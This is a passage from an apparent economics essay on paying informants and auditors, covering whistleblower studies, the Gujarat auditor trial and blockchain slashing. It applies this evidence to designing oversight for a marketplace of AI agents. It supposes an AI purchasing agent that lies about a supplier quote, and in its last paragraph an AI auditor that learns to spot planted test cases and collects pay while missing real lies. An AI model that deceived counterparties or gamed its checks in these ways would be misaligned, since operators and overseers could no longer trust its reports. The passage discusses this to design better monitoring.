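Studies of companies after an accusation come a little closer to showing what managers did. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at accused companies, compared with control companies, and stayed lower for at least two years. The study used government records of retaliation cases from 2003 to 2010, according to Constantine Cannon's *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*. Most of these cases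 came before the SEC could pay anyone under the new programme, so the results concern the effect of a report, whatever its motive. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when the accounts are at their worst, and a better year often follows a very bad one.

Kuang, Lee and Qin (2021), in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that companies facing outside allegations had significantly higher audit fees. This was true even when the allegations were frivolous, so false reports cost companies money too. Part of the increase may have compensated auditors for taking on a riskier client, but part of it probably paid for more work. When auditors made a greater effort in the year of the allegation, the company was less likely to correct that year's accounts later. The auditors may have caught the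 errors in time, although it is also possible that nobody found them. The higher fees are still the most direct sign in these studies that an outside report makes a company look harder.

### Reports that stay inside the company

A company can also learn about misconduct from its own staff. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) examined more than 1.2 million records of internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX, which sells whistleblower hotlines, according to NAVEX's *Research whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*.

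CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of an internal whistleblowing system, roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six companies do, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent lower settlements. The published version also reported fewer and smaller government fines.

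The link between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits is surprising, because companies with more wrongdoing should have more reports and more lawsuits. Good management might explain both a busy hotline and few lawsuits, without one causing the other. Hotline reports could also reduce lawsuits by warning managers early enough to fix a problem or bury it. The researchers found no evidence that companies with active hotlines had more reports made to regulators. That could be because the companies were fixing problems or because they were persuading people to keep quiet.

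Critics of outside rewards worry that employees will stop using these internal channels. Iwasaki's model predicts that large rewards will have this effect, but Dey and colleagues did not find it. The share of suing employees who had told their company first was about the same before and after the three court rulings, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large fall unlikely.

The share of suits that follow an internal complaint could stay the same even if larger rewards led more employees to bypass the company. If a court had 20 suits, 10 of them from employees who first complained at work, a larger reward might attract five more from employees who skip the internal complaint and five from employees whose complaints the company ignored. Half of the 30 suits would still follow an internal complaint. The data also leave out every problem that a company solved before anyone sued. The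 evidence so far gives little support to the fear that rewards reduce internal reporting, but nobody has measured all the reports that employees might have made internally.

Companies can also discourage reports through ordinary pay. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting. The misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Stock options give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. They lose their value if a scandal pushes the share price below that fixed price, so employees who hold them have a reason to keep misconduct quiet.

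The pattern does not prove that managers granted options to buy silence. Fast-growing companies often pay in options because they are short of cash, and they may also be under more pressure to exaggerate their results. But options can discourage reporting whatever the managers intended. If a proven report would make a start-up engineer's $250,000 of options worthless, a $200,000 bounty would leave her $50,000 worse off, even if she were certain to receive it.

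Stock options also weaken the argument that a company can't afford to buy the silence of many witnesses. To bribe witnesses, a company has to find them and bargain with each one, but it can grant options to every employee, which gives even witnesses it doesn't know about a reason to stay silent. Bounties for suppliers and independent monitoring firms avoid this problem because those informants own no shares in the operator.

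### Britain's argument over paying informants

British regulators rejected rewards before most of this evidence existed. In 2014, after studying the American programmes, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority wrote in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* that they saw no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also feared that rewards would encourage malicious reports and entrapment, damage companies' internal channels and have high running costs, while benefiting only a few informants. According to Law360's *Whistleblower Rewards May Soon Materialize In UK*, the government and other agencies relied on these conclusions when they also rejected rewards.

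Nyreröd and Spagnolo replied in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021) that the American record did not support the main objections. The court rulings support them on the number and quality of reports, though the increase was modest. The low federal cost of health care suits also weakens part of the objection about expense, but a smaller country would have to set up a programme for far fewer cases.

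Less evidence is available about malicious reports. As Leder-Luis notes, courts dismiss some good cases and nervous companies settle some bad ones, so outcomes are a poor guide to informants' honesty. A count of failed suits would include those brought by liars and those brought by honest people who lacked evidence.

Eliza Lockhart made a broader case for rewards in research for the Royal United Services Institute (2024), a defence and security think tank. As Oxford Law Blogs (2025) summarises it, most potential whistleblowers weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and American rewards made reporting a rational choice when it had previously been irrational. The resulting tips, in this account, made enforcement more successful and efficient. Like the SEC's yearly totals, these programme data lack a comparison group. Lockhart's description of informants is also slightly too simple, since most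 of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample spoke up without any prospect of a reward. Lockhart also stresses that informants need to know that a substantive tip will lead to an investigation, as weighing gains and losses suggests.

The leadership of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has gone from doubting whistleblower payments to supporting them. In 2018 its director, David Green, suggested that paying whistleblowers "just isn't British", according to WilmerHale's *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024). BCLP's *Incentivising whistleblowers* quotes a later director, Nick Ephgrave, as saying in February 2024, "I think we should pay whistleblowers." Freshfields reports that Ephgrave also complained of a "brain drain", in which British informants take their evidence to American programmes and Britain loses the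 benefit of the cases.

WilmerHale argued that money would have a limited effect on the number and quality of reports without better protection and real penalties for retaliation. The American suits give some support to this view. The law offered employees up to 30 percent of the recovery, but four in five of those who had raised the problem at work described retaliation.

By June 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, was introducing a reward programme on the American model, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Economic Crime Group* (2025). If HMRC publishes the number of tips before and after the change, and how much tax they helped recover, researchers could test the 2014 objections on British informants. To find out whether companies became more honest, they would also need a measure that does not depend on tips, such as random tax audits.

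## Experiments with paid informants and auditors

In a laboratory, researchers see every participant's choice, so they can measure even the misconduct that nobody reports. They also decide who can earn a reward. In most of these experiments, rewards made people more willing to report, but there is less evidence that rewards prevented misconduct. The clearest change in companies' behavior came from a trial in India, where factory auditors eventually earned more for accurate readings, whether or not they found a violation.

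### A company made of students

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, recruited 471 students in California. Chance put some of them into three-person companies and made the rest members of the public. Each company first worked through sums and painting quizzes together, to build some loyalty. The main game then had four steps:

1. Two employees add numbers. Each earns $1 per correct answer and puts another 50 cents into a company fund, which can reach $12.
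2. The manager, who earns a fixed $12, can double the fund by solving eight of 12 harder problems, or by breaking a rule. Breaking the rule takes $1 from each of six members of the public.
3. The manager receives half of the fund and each employee a quarter, so the employees also profit when the manager breaks the rule.
4. Each employee chooses whether to report a manager who breaks the rule. A report costs the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public gets nothing back.

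In half of the versions an informant also received $5, which turned the loss of $2.50 into a gain of $2.50.

Butler and colleagues asked all 206 employees in advance what they would do if their manager broke the rule. This gave them an answer from every employee, even though only about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke it. But what people calmly plan to do may differ from what they do just after seeing a manager cheat.

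In studies of real fraud, cases with an informant may have differed from the rest for reasons unrelated to money. Experiments can address this weakness because researchers decide which groups can earn a reward and assign participants to groups at random, so such differences should roughly even out.

Researchers in a laboratory also know how much misconduct there was. This matters because the number of reports alone doesn't show whether a new law worked, as Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) explained in *Whistleblower Protection*. If the number stays the same, the law may have failed, or it may have made people more willing to report and so prevented some of the misconduct. For example, employees file 20 reports whether they report 20 percent of 100 violations or 40 percent of 50.

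The drawback of this control is that the stakes are very small. An informant in Butler and colleagues' game risked $2.50, and only one of the session's four paid stages counted towards earnings. The kitchen company's employee, by contrast, expected to lose $150,000. The experiments can therefore show which motives matter and whether each one encourages or discourages reporting, but a marketplace cannot use them to set the size of a bounty.

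### Rewards and public approval

Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that a manager's violation cost them money. In some versions, members of the public could send an informant a smiling, neutral or frowning face.

| The public | Employees willing to report without a reward | Employees willing to report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
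| Unaware of its loss, could send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its loss, could send messages | 18% | 57% |

Across all versions of the experiment, about 17 percent of employees were willing to report without a reward and 46 percent with one. Rewards worked well when the public could pass judgment, and nobody sent a frowning face to a paid informant. These results do not support some critics' fear that people will see paid informants as greedy and that employees who expect this will keep quiet.

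The reward had no effect in one case, when the public knew about its loss but couldn't send messages. Butler and colleagues guessed that employees in that version may have already felt a duty to the victims, and that the money weakened it. Each of the two groups had fewer than 25 employees, so another experiment would have to find the same pattern before a marketplace relied on it.

The kitchen company's lie resembles the cases in which the victim is unaware of the loss, because the motor supplier doesn't know that the quote was false. Rewards had a large effect in those cases. But the prospect of public judgment made employees about 15 percentage points less willing to report, perhaps because they expected people who didn't understand the harm to see them as disloyal. A marketplace should therefore keep informants' names out of its announcements, even when nobody could retaliate against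 them.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about deterrence. Fewer managers broke the rule when employees could earn rewards, but so few broke it overall that chance could explain the difference. The penalty was also weak. A manager who broke the rule gained $6 if the employees filled the fund, while the expected fine was only about $4 even when 59 percent of employees were willing to report. A marketplace could have the same problem if it offered a generous bounty but set a small forfeiture.

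### Fines for silence, and rewards that are too small

A marketplace could also penalise people who know about misconduct and say nothing. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared such penalties with rewards in an experiment with 505 participants in Germany. The experiment avoided words such as "misconduct" so that participants would respond to the payments rather than the label.

Five people each started with 100 points, worth €5. One of them could keep this equal split or choose another that raised their own points and one other person's to 120, left two people with 100, and cut one to 60. One of the people with 100 points didn't learn of the choice but could take points from the person who made it. Anyone else could pay 6 points to inform the person who hadn't learned of it. Some groups were rewarded for reporting, some were fined for staying silent, and some only read in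 their instructions that they were obliged to report.

Reporting cost 6 points, and the reward for reporting or the fine for staying silent was either 10 or 50 points. Under either incentive, someone who reported ended up 4 points better off than someone who stayed silent when the amount was 10, and 44 points better off when it was 50. Someone who cared only about the final number of points, and not about risk, would therefore have behaved the same under both. Yet fines increased reporting the most, probably because people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Rewards and the instruction alone also increased reporting.

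Outside the laboratory, fines for silence have two problems. An authority can fine only people it knows had the information, and it often needs informants because it doesn't know who those people are. An AI agent's log could help, since the company's systems may record which employees opened it. But the threat of a fine also gives employees a reason not to open the log, just as the stake gives their employer a reason to stay ignorant. Schmolke and Utikal's participants could not avoid learning what had happened, so their experiment does not measure this effect.

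People who had lost points were more likely to report than people who had gained points or broken even. In a second experiment, with 364 participants, these victims reported more often when the person who could punish had also lost points. That result favours giving the motor supplier a simple way to complain to someone else who is hurt by lies, such as a marketplace that loses honest traders because of them, rather than to the kitchen company, which profits from the false quote.

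A small reward may lead to less reporting than no reward. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked people to imagine discovering fraud by their employer under laws that protected whistleblowers, required reporting, fined people for silence, or offered a high or low reward. People who already felt strongly that they should report gave similar answers in every setting. People who felt little duty were most willing to report when the reward was high or when silence would bring a fine. Feldman and Lobel concluded that money can sometimes reduce reporting. An employee who would have reported out of conscience may see a small payment as an insult, or as a sign that reporting is for people who want money.

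The participants were responding to an imaginary case, and the differences between the settings were small. They also predicted that they would report more often than other people would, which suggests that some overstated their own willingness to report. Schmolke and Utikal cite research in which people's stated intention to report was only weakly related to whether they did.

In a field experiment described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Some could earn money for reporting an absence, and some saw examples of the penalties an absent colleague might face. Fiorin found that rewards can backfire because people object to being paid for harming others.

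That objection may be weaker when an AI agent has told the lie, since the report doesn't directly accuse a colleague. But it could still apply if the company is likely to blame the engineer who set up the agent. A marketplace could reduce the problem by making clear that the forfeiture comes out of the company's stake and does not punish staff for honest mistakes. If the marketplace pays employees, the payment should be large enough to persuade people who feel no duty to report, because a token sum could put off conscientious informants without attracting the others.

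### Protection that attracts false reports

Protection from dismissal is the main alternative to a reward, but it too can encourage false reports. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' game, an employer may break a rule, an employee may report it, and a prosecutor decides whether to investigate. The employer can then dismiss the employee, and would like to dismiss unproductive employees whether or not they report anything. If any report brings protection, an unproductive employee can keep her job by making one up.

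The researchers compared three versions that offered the employee protection with one that offered none. In the first, any report protected her. In the second, a report protected her only if it led to an investigation, and in the third, only if the investigation confirmed the misconduct.

All three forms of protection made employees more willing to report real misconduct. But when every report brought protection, unproductive employees also filed false ones. Prosecutors noticed that reports had become less reliable and responded to them less often, so misconduct did not fall as the theory had predicted. The published version, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), likewise reports that protection improved detection and deterrence less than predicted.

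When protection depended on confirmed misconduct, employees filed far fewer false reports than when every report brought protection, and employers broke the rule less often. Making protection depend on an investigation did not change behaviour much.

This is a reason to be cautious about covering an informant's lost wages after any honest report. The offer would persuade more good informants to come forward, but it would also attract employees who expect to lose their jobs and can describe an innocent message as suspicious. Paying only after proof would discourage them, but honest employees whose evidence falls just short would get nothing. Which error is worse depends on how well the marketplace can investigate. If it has its own copy of the messages and can check a report in an hour, it can protect people before their reports are proven. If each report takes weeks, too many weak ones could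 lead its staff to ignore good ones, as the prosecutors did.

Firms that monitor AI agents could behave like the unproductive employees. Suppose the kitchen company plans to replace its monitoring firm because the firm's software is poor. If the marketplace forbids operators from dropping a monitor that has filed a report, the firm has a strong incentive to file one.

### Paying one conspirator to report another

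Some misconduct requires agents from more than one operator. If the purchasing agent and a competitor's agent agree on a maximum price for motors, both operators hold evidence and both could lose their stakes. Competition authorities often offer leniency in such cases, which means a lower fine for a cartel member that reports the others.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) tested leniency and rewards in a repeated market game. With fines alone, participants formed fewer cartels, but those cartels charged higher prices. Members were willing to pay a fine themselves to punish a partner who had undercut them, and this threat discouraged undercutting. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When members could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

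In an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, which Schmolke and Utikal describe, cartel members could also earn a reward for reporting, but participants formed many cartels and prices stayed high. The design differed in at least two ways that could matter. Participants played only once, so they had no future cooperation to lose, and the informant's reward consisted of the fines that the other members paid.

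A reward equal to the other operator's entire stake only moves money from one operator to the other. Suppose two operators each have $1 million at stake, and the one that reports keeps its own stake and receives all of the other's. Together they lose nothing, so two friendly operators could fix prices, stage a report whenever discovery seemed likely, and share the money afterwards. If the reward were only 20 percent of the other's stake, they would lose $800,000 between them.

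At that lower rate, the scheme also gives each operator a reason to search its own logs. If the kitchen company finds the agreement first, it keeps its $1 million and earns $200,000. If its competitor finds it first, the kitchen company loses the full $1 million. This could overcome the reluctance to look that a stake normally creates, but only for misconduct that needs an accomplice, which the invented motor quote did not.

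### Auditors chosen by the factories they inspected

Participants in a laboratory game know that the session will soon end, but the best field evidence on how to pay for detection comes from a trial that ran for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting factories there must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

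Under the normal system, which continued at about half of the plants, each plant chose its auditor and paid for the report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

For the other plants the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
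- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

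The researchers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the normal system and found that the auditors' reports were unreliable. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 percent just below it. In the repeat readings, 59 percent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

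The reforms cut false readings of this kind by about 80 percent, to roughly one in twenty. Some firms audited both groups of plants at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it and set its pay. The improvement was therefore not just a result of better auditors moving to the reformed plants.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate is imprecise enough that an effect close to zero would also fit the data. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of a few extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

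The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. If a marketplace takes only a small part of the stake for minor lies, better auditors may therefore do little to prevent them.

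Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence on two of the changes, from comparisons that were not randomised. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump elsewhere. At plants under the normal system, auditors became more accurate after one of their other clients had received a repeat visit, which suggests that they had begun to expect more repeat visits.

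The researchers also argued that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business despite the checks. The failure of Gujarat's existing rules supports that argument. Auditors already had to renew their certificates every two years, risked losing them for false reports, and could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Forcing AI operators to change auditors regularly might fail in the same way if the operators pick the replacements.

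### How to pay an auditor of AI agents

An auditor hired by the kitchen company to examine its purchasing agent can expect more work if she finds nothing, as auditors in Gujarat could under the old system. The marketplace could instead assign the auditor, pay her from a fee that all operators share, give her its own copy of the messages, and have someone else repeat some of her audits.

These changes would also affect the company's decision to monitor. An auditor who doesn't depend on the company can find a lie the company has chosen not to look for, much as an informant can under the outside bounty. If audits affected the chances of proof as much as that bounty does, the company would pay up to $20,000 a quarter to monitor its agent.

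A bounty for each lie found would also free the auditor from the company's influence, but it would reward exaggeration. Suppose the marketplace repeats a fifth of all audits and charges an auditor $10,000 when the repeat shows she was wrong. If she reports a message as a lie when she believes it is harmless, she loses about $2,000 on average, so she has no reason to do it. With a $200,000 bounty and an adjudicator who upholds one false finding in ten, the same report would earn her $20,000 on average, ten times the expected charge. The SEC's limits on awards to outside accountants remove some of this temptation.

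No trial has compared paying auditors for accuracy with paying them a bounty. But an auditor doesn't need a bounty to compensate her for retaliation or to get her to look at the evidence, because examining it is already her job. Independence and repeat checks probably matter more for her. A bounty makes more sense for an employee or a supplier, whom the marketplace could not have hired in advance because it didn't know what they would see.

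Accuracy pay doesn't rule out bribes. Suppose an honest audit would cost the kitchen company its $1 million stake, and a repeat audit would always find the same lie. If the marketplace repeats a share r of audits, a false clean report saves the company (1 − r) × $1 million on average. A corrupt auditor who would lose an amount A if caught expects to lose r × A. The company cannot offer her enough if

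A > $1 million × (1 − r)/r.

If the marketplace repeats one audit in five, the auditor must stand to lose more than $4 million, which few could pay. That threshold falls to $1 million if it repeats half of audits, and to $250,000 if it repeats four in five. A second pollution reading requires another visit to the plant, but an AI system might reread a log in a few minutes, so a marketplace could repeat most audits. The second audit should use a different system from the first, because two copies of the same model may miss the same lie and their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy.

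An auditor's accuracy is hard to measure when misconduct is rare. In Gujarat, more than 40 percent of the repeat readings exceeded the limit, so an auditor who approved everything was often wrong. If the purchasing agent lies in 5 percent of quarters, an auditor who never opens the log and always reports it is clean will be right 95 percent of the time.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical answer by the economist David Rahman, which is to change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this because pollution already varies from day to day. Making such changes would be easy with negotiation logs. The marketplace could add invented quotes to some of the copies it sends to auditors, pay the auditors according to how many they find, and discard the planted cases so that no operator loses money because of them.

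## Automated bounties where stakes are forfeited on blockchains

On some blockchains, participants already post a stake that they forfeit if someone proves a violation, and whoever proves it receives a reward. A program holds the stake and adjudicates reports, so forfeiture follows a proven report within minutes or days. These systems detect some violations almost perfectly. But as Polinsky described for private enforcers, looking for violations stops being profitable when they become rare.

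### How a validator loses its stake

Ethereum is a public ledger of payments and programs, and many independent computers keep matching copies of it. Its *validators* take turns proposing the next batch of transactions, called a block, and vote on which blocks to accept. To run a validator, an operator deposits at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and earns a return if the validator does its job. A validator is a little like the purchasing agent, since it is software that acts for an operator with money at stake.

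Each validator signs its blocks and votes with a secret key. It must not contradict itself, for instance by signing two different blocks for the same turn, because that could help an attacker create two versions of the ledger. The two signed messages are all the proof anyone needs. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a technical guide to Ethereum, the process then works like this:

1. Someone watching the network notices the two messages and passes them on.
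2. The validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes them in it.
3. The other validators confirm that the same key signed both messages. The offender immediately loses an initial penalty and has to leave the network, but its stake stays locked for about 36 days.
4. Halfway through that period, the offender pays a second penalty, which grows with the amount of stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing.
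5. For the whole 36 days, the offender also pays the usual small penalties for missing votes.

Ethereum's Pectra upgrade of 2025 changed both penalties. *Electra*, the specification for the part of the upgrade that covers validators, sets the initial penalty at B/4,096, down from B/32, where B is the validator's stake. The second penalty is roughly 3SB/T, capped at B, where S is the total stake slashed in the 36-day window and T is the total stake on the network. The old rules rounded this penalty down to a whole number of ETH, usually zero. The table gives the amounts for a 32-ETH validator, assuming T is 36 million ETH.

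| | Before Pectra | Since Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| Initial penalty | 1 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Whistleblower reward | 0.0625 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Second penalty, one validator slashed | 0 | 0.00009 ETH |
| Second penalty, 1,000 validators slashed | 0 | 0.085 ETH |
| Second penalty, a third of all stake slashed | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The initial penalty is now about $34, at the September 2025 price of about $4,300 per ETH. For an isolated offence, the validator loses more from missed votes, a loss that eth2book put at up to 0.083 ETH when the network had 500,000 validators.

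The initial penalty fell because Pectra also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) identified the greater slashing risk for large validators as the main concern about that change. Under the old rate, a validator with the maximum balance would have lost 64 ETH at once for one mistake, compared with 0.5 ETH now.

The second penalty lets the network treat accidents and attacks differently without anyone judging intentions, because an attack on the ledger needs many validators to misbehave together. Designers of a marketplace for AI agents should be careful about copying it, because if hundreds of operators use the same model and an update makes it lie, their agents will all misbehave in the same week without conspiring.

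### Who collects the reward, and who gets slashed

Ethereum's code contains a whistleblower reward of B/4,096, with seven eighths for whoever found the evidence and one eighth for the proposer, the validator that puts it in a block. In practice the proposer receives all of it. eth2book explains that a proposer could copy someone else's report and claim the finder's share, so the network doesn't try to pay finders separately. A marketplace would have the same problem if reports passed through people who could claim the bounty themselves. To prevent this, it could let informants file a sealed, time-stamped copy first.

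People who search for violations on Ethereum therefore earn nothing unless they also propose the block that includes the report. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), the protocol's design paper, assumed that any honest validator who saw a violation would report it. That assumption has held up well so far. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to May 15, 2023, and 81 percent of them came within ten turns of the offence, or about two minutes. eth2book credits volunteers who run detection software, and notes that the network needs only one.

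So Ethereum is weak evidence that bounties produce detection, but better evidence that detection can take little effort when the proof is public. Ethereum's operators also have no reason to avoid monitoring their validators. In the condition for looking, the kitchen company had a reason not to monitor because monitoring raised the chance of proof from 10 to 60 percent. A validator's contradictory messages are visible to everyone whether or not its operator monitors it, so monitoring can only reduce the expected forfeiture.

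Rated Network's *Slashings*, a running count, shows 573 slashed validators in 151 events, the most recent in March 2026. For comparison, Cryptonewz (2025) put the number of active validators at more than 1.2 million in September 2025. Almost all the known cases were accidents. According to eth2book, every slashing but one appears to have happened because an operator ran the same key on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. The exception was a validator that attacked a service that delivers blocks to proposers.

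In September 2025, 39 validators lost money in one incident. Cryptonewz reported that investigators suspected a second set of machines running the same keys, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that the cause may have been a mistake made while moving a validator. The lack of attacks could mean that the penalties deter attackers, or that few people wanted to attack this way. The counts fit both explanations, but they suggest that a purely mechanical rule will mostly catch careless operators.

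### Reporting yourself for the bounty

An operator with many validators will sometimes propose the block that contains proof that one of its own validators broke the rules. Before Pectra, the reward would have returned a sixteenth of the initial penalty to the operator, and now it returns all of it. The operator still loses money when it reports itself, because it also pays for missed votes and any second penalty, and earns no return on voting while the stake is locked. Without those losses, it could break the rule and report itself for free.

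A reward larger than the offender's total loss would make staged violations profitable, as Garoupa and Klerman warned. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) gives an example in which the deposit is 10 ETH and the expected reward for finding an error is 1,000 ETH. Someone could submit a wrong answer, challenge it from a second account, and make 990 ETH without doing any useful work.

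Even a reward below the forfeited amount can be too large if the violator benefits from the violation itself. This matters for *rollups*, systems that save money by processing transactions away from Ethereum and posting the results to it. An optimistic rollup accepts each result unless someone proves it wrong within a challenge period, usually about a week. Whoever posts results puts up a stake. A false result can delay other people's withdrawals even if it is proven wrong, and some attackers may want that delay.

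On Arbitrum One, a large optimistic rollup, posting a result requires a stake of 3,600 ETH. An attacker could post a false result to cause a delay, then challenge it from another account to win back part of the stake. The delay would cost the attacker 1,800 ETH if the challenger's reward were half of the stake, and 3,564 ETH if it were 1 percent. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives this kind of self-dealing as the reason defenders receive only 1 percent of the confiscated money, while the rest goes to the project's treasury. Other designs pay the challenger more and destroy the remainder. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes a version that pays half of the stake to the challenger and destroys the other half.

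A marketplace shouldn't use Arbitrum's 1 percent rate to reward employees who report misconduct. Arbitrum can pay so little because its defenders get their deposits back, run cheap software and face no retaliation. The kitchen company's employee expected to lose $150,000 by reporting, and 1 percent of a $1 million stake is only $10,000.

Arbitrum's deposits are a bigger obstacle than its rewards, since fully resolving a dispute can require challenge deposits of 1,110 ETH. Arbitrum therefore lets strangers pool their money behind a challenge. They don't need to trust each other because each can rerun the computation and confirm that the challenge is right. Pooling might also help an honest informant who can't afford a report deposit, but only if she can show backers her evidence without exposing herself or the company's secrets.

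### The verifier's dilemma

Contradictory signatures are easy to spot, but checking a rollup's results means redoing the computation. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named the resulting problem the *verifier's dilemma*. At the time, Ethereum relied on miners, who raced to add blocks and were supposed to check each other's blocks for free. As Teutsch and Reitwießner explain, a miner who stopped to check a long computation fell behind, while one who skipped the check risked building on an invalid block. They blame this dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

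A bounty for finding violations reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a check costs k, catches a violation with probability d if there is one, and pays a bounty of B. If a share π of the results break the rules, a check earns πdB on average. People who check for the money will do so only if

π ≥ k/(dB).

Suppose it costs $2 to check one of the purchasing agent's negotiations, checks catch half of the lies, and the bounty is $2,000. Checkers then break even only if at least 0.2 percent of negotiations contain a lie. If the rate falls to 0.1 percent, each check earns $1 on average and costs $2, so the checkers stop. Operators who notice this can let their agents lie again until checking becomes worthwhile. The bounty therefore keeps the rate of lying near 0.2 percent and cannot drive it to zero on its own.

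The dilemma is worst for minor offences that are expensive to investigate. With a bounty of $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.002 percent, or one negotiation in 50,000, which most marketplaces could tolerate. But if human review costs $100 per negotiation and the offence is minor enough that the bounty is only $2,000, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) derives a similar threshold from a game between someone who posts results and someone who may check them. The checker also has a stake and loses it if a false result gets through. In the $2,000 example, the threshold would halve to 0.1 percent if the checker also staked $2,000.

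They also found that adding checkers makes false results more common, because the checkers have to share the reward. In one example, a check costs $1, the person posting results stakes $1 million, each checker stakes $100,000, and the poster can steal $1 billion with a successful false result. About one result in 1.1 million is false with one checker, compared with about one in 190,000 with 12. Each of the 12 checks less than half the time, and the chance that at least one checks is the same as with a single checker.

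This complicates the earlier advice to have so many independent witnesses that the operator cannot afford to buy their silence. That advice still holds for people who come across evidence in their ordinary work. But monitoring firms have to pay to search, so a marketplace might do better to hire a few of them and verify their work.

The dilemma also affects proposals to verify AI training on a blockchain. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) concludes that rewarding verifiers for catching cheats does not solve the dilemma if the reward has any upper limit.

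### Planting errors to keep people looking

In Truebit, people pay others to run computations too large for Ethereum. Its designers, Teutsch and Reitwießner, reasoned that paying people to check the results would not make them check carefully, and that paying them only when they found errors would not work if they expected to find none. They therefore designed Truebit to pay people for finding errors and to ensure that there are some to find.

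The solver, who runs the computation, prepares a correct answer and a wrong one and commits to both in a coded form that hides them. A random draw then decides which answer the solver must submit, and it selects the wrong one in about one of every 1,000 tasks. The draw combines a secret number that the solver committed to earlier with data from the next Ethereum block. The solver therefore can't predict the draw when preparing the answers, and checkers can't learn the outcome until they have decided whether to challenge. Anyone who catches a planted error wins a jackpot. The solver then proves that the error was planted and reveals the correct answer, so the customer still receives it.

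Planting errors can make checking profitable even if nobody cheats. If one in 1,000 negotiations contains a planted error, a checker who spends $2 on each negotiation and finds half of the errors breaks even with a jackpot of $4,000.

Truebit funds its jackpot by taxing customers, and its designers estimated the tax at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of each computation. A $10 task would carry a tax of $50 to $500. The tax is this high partly because the system needs enough money to attract several checkers to each task. When three or more people claim the same jackpot, the total payout shrinks, which discourages one person from claiming it through several accounts. The designers also had to address an attack that this rule made possible, in which someone could file a hundred claims on one planted error to wipe out the jackpot and scare off honest checkers, then submit a false result.

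Landis also noted that if only certain accounts plant errors, such as those of the foundation behind a rollup, checkers may learn to examine only those accounts. For the same reason, a marketplace that added false quotes to auditors' copies of negotiation logs would have to spread them across all operators. The quotes would also have to resemble real lies. Otherwise an AI auditor could learn to recognise the planted quotes and be paid for finding them while missing everything else.

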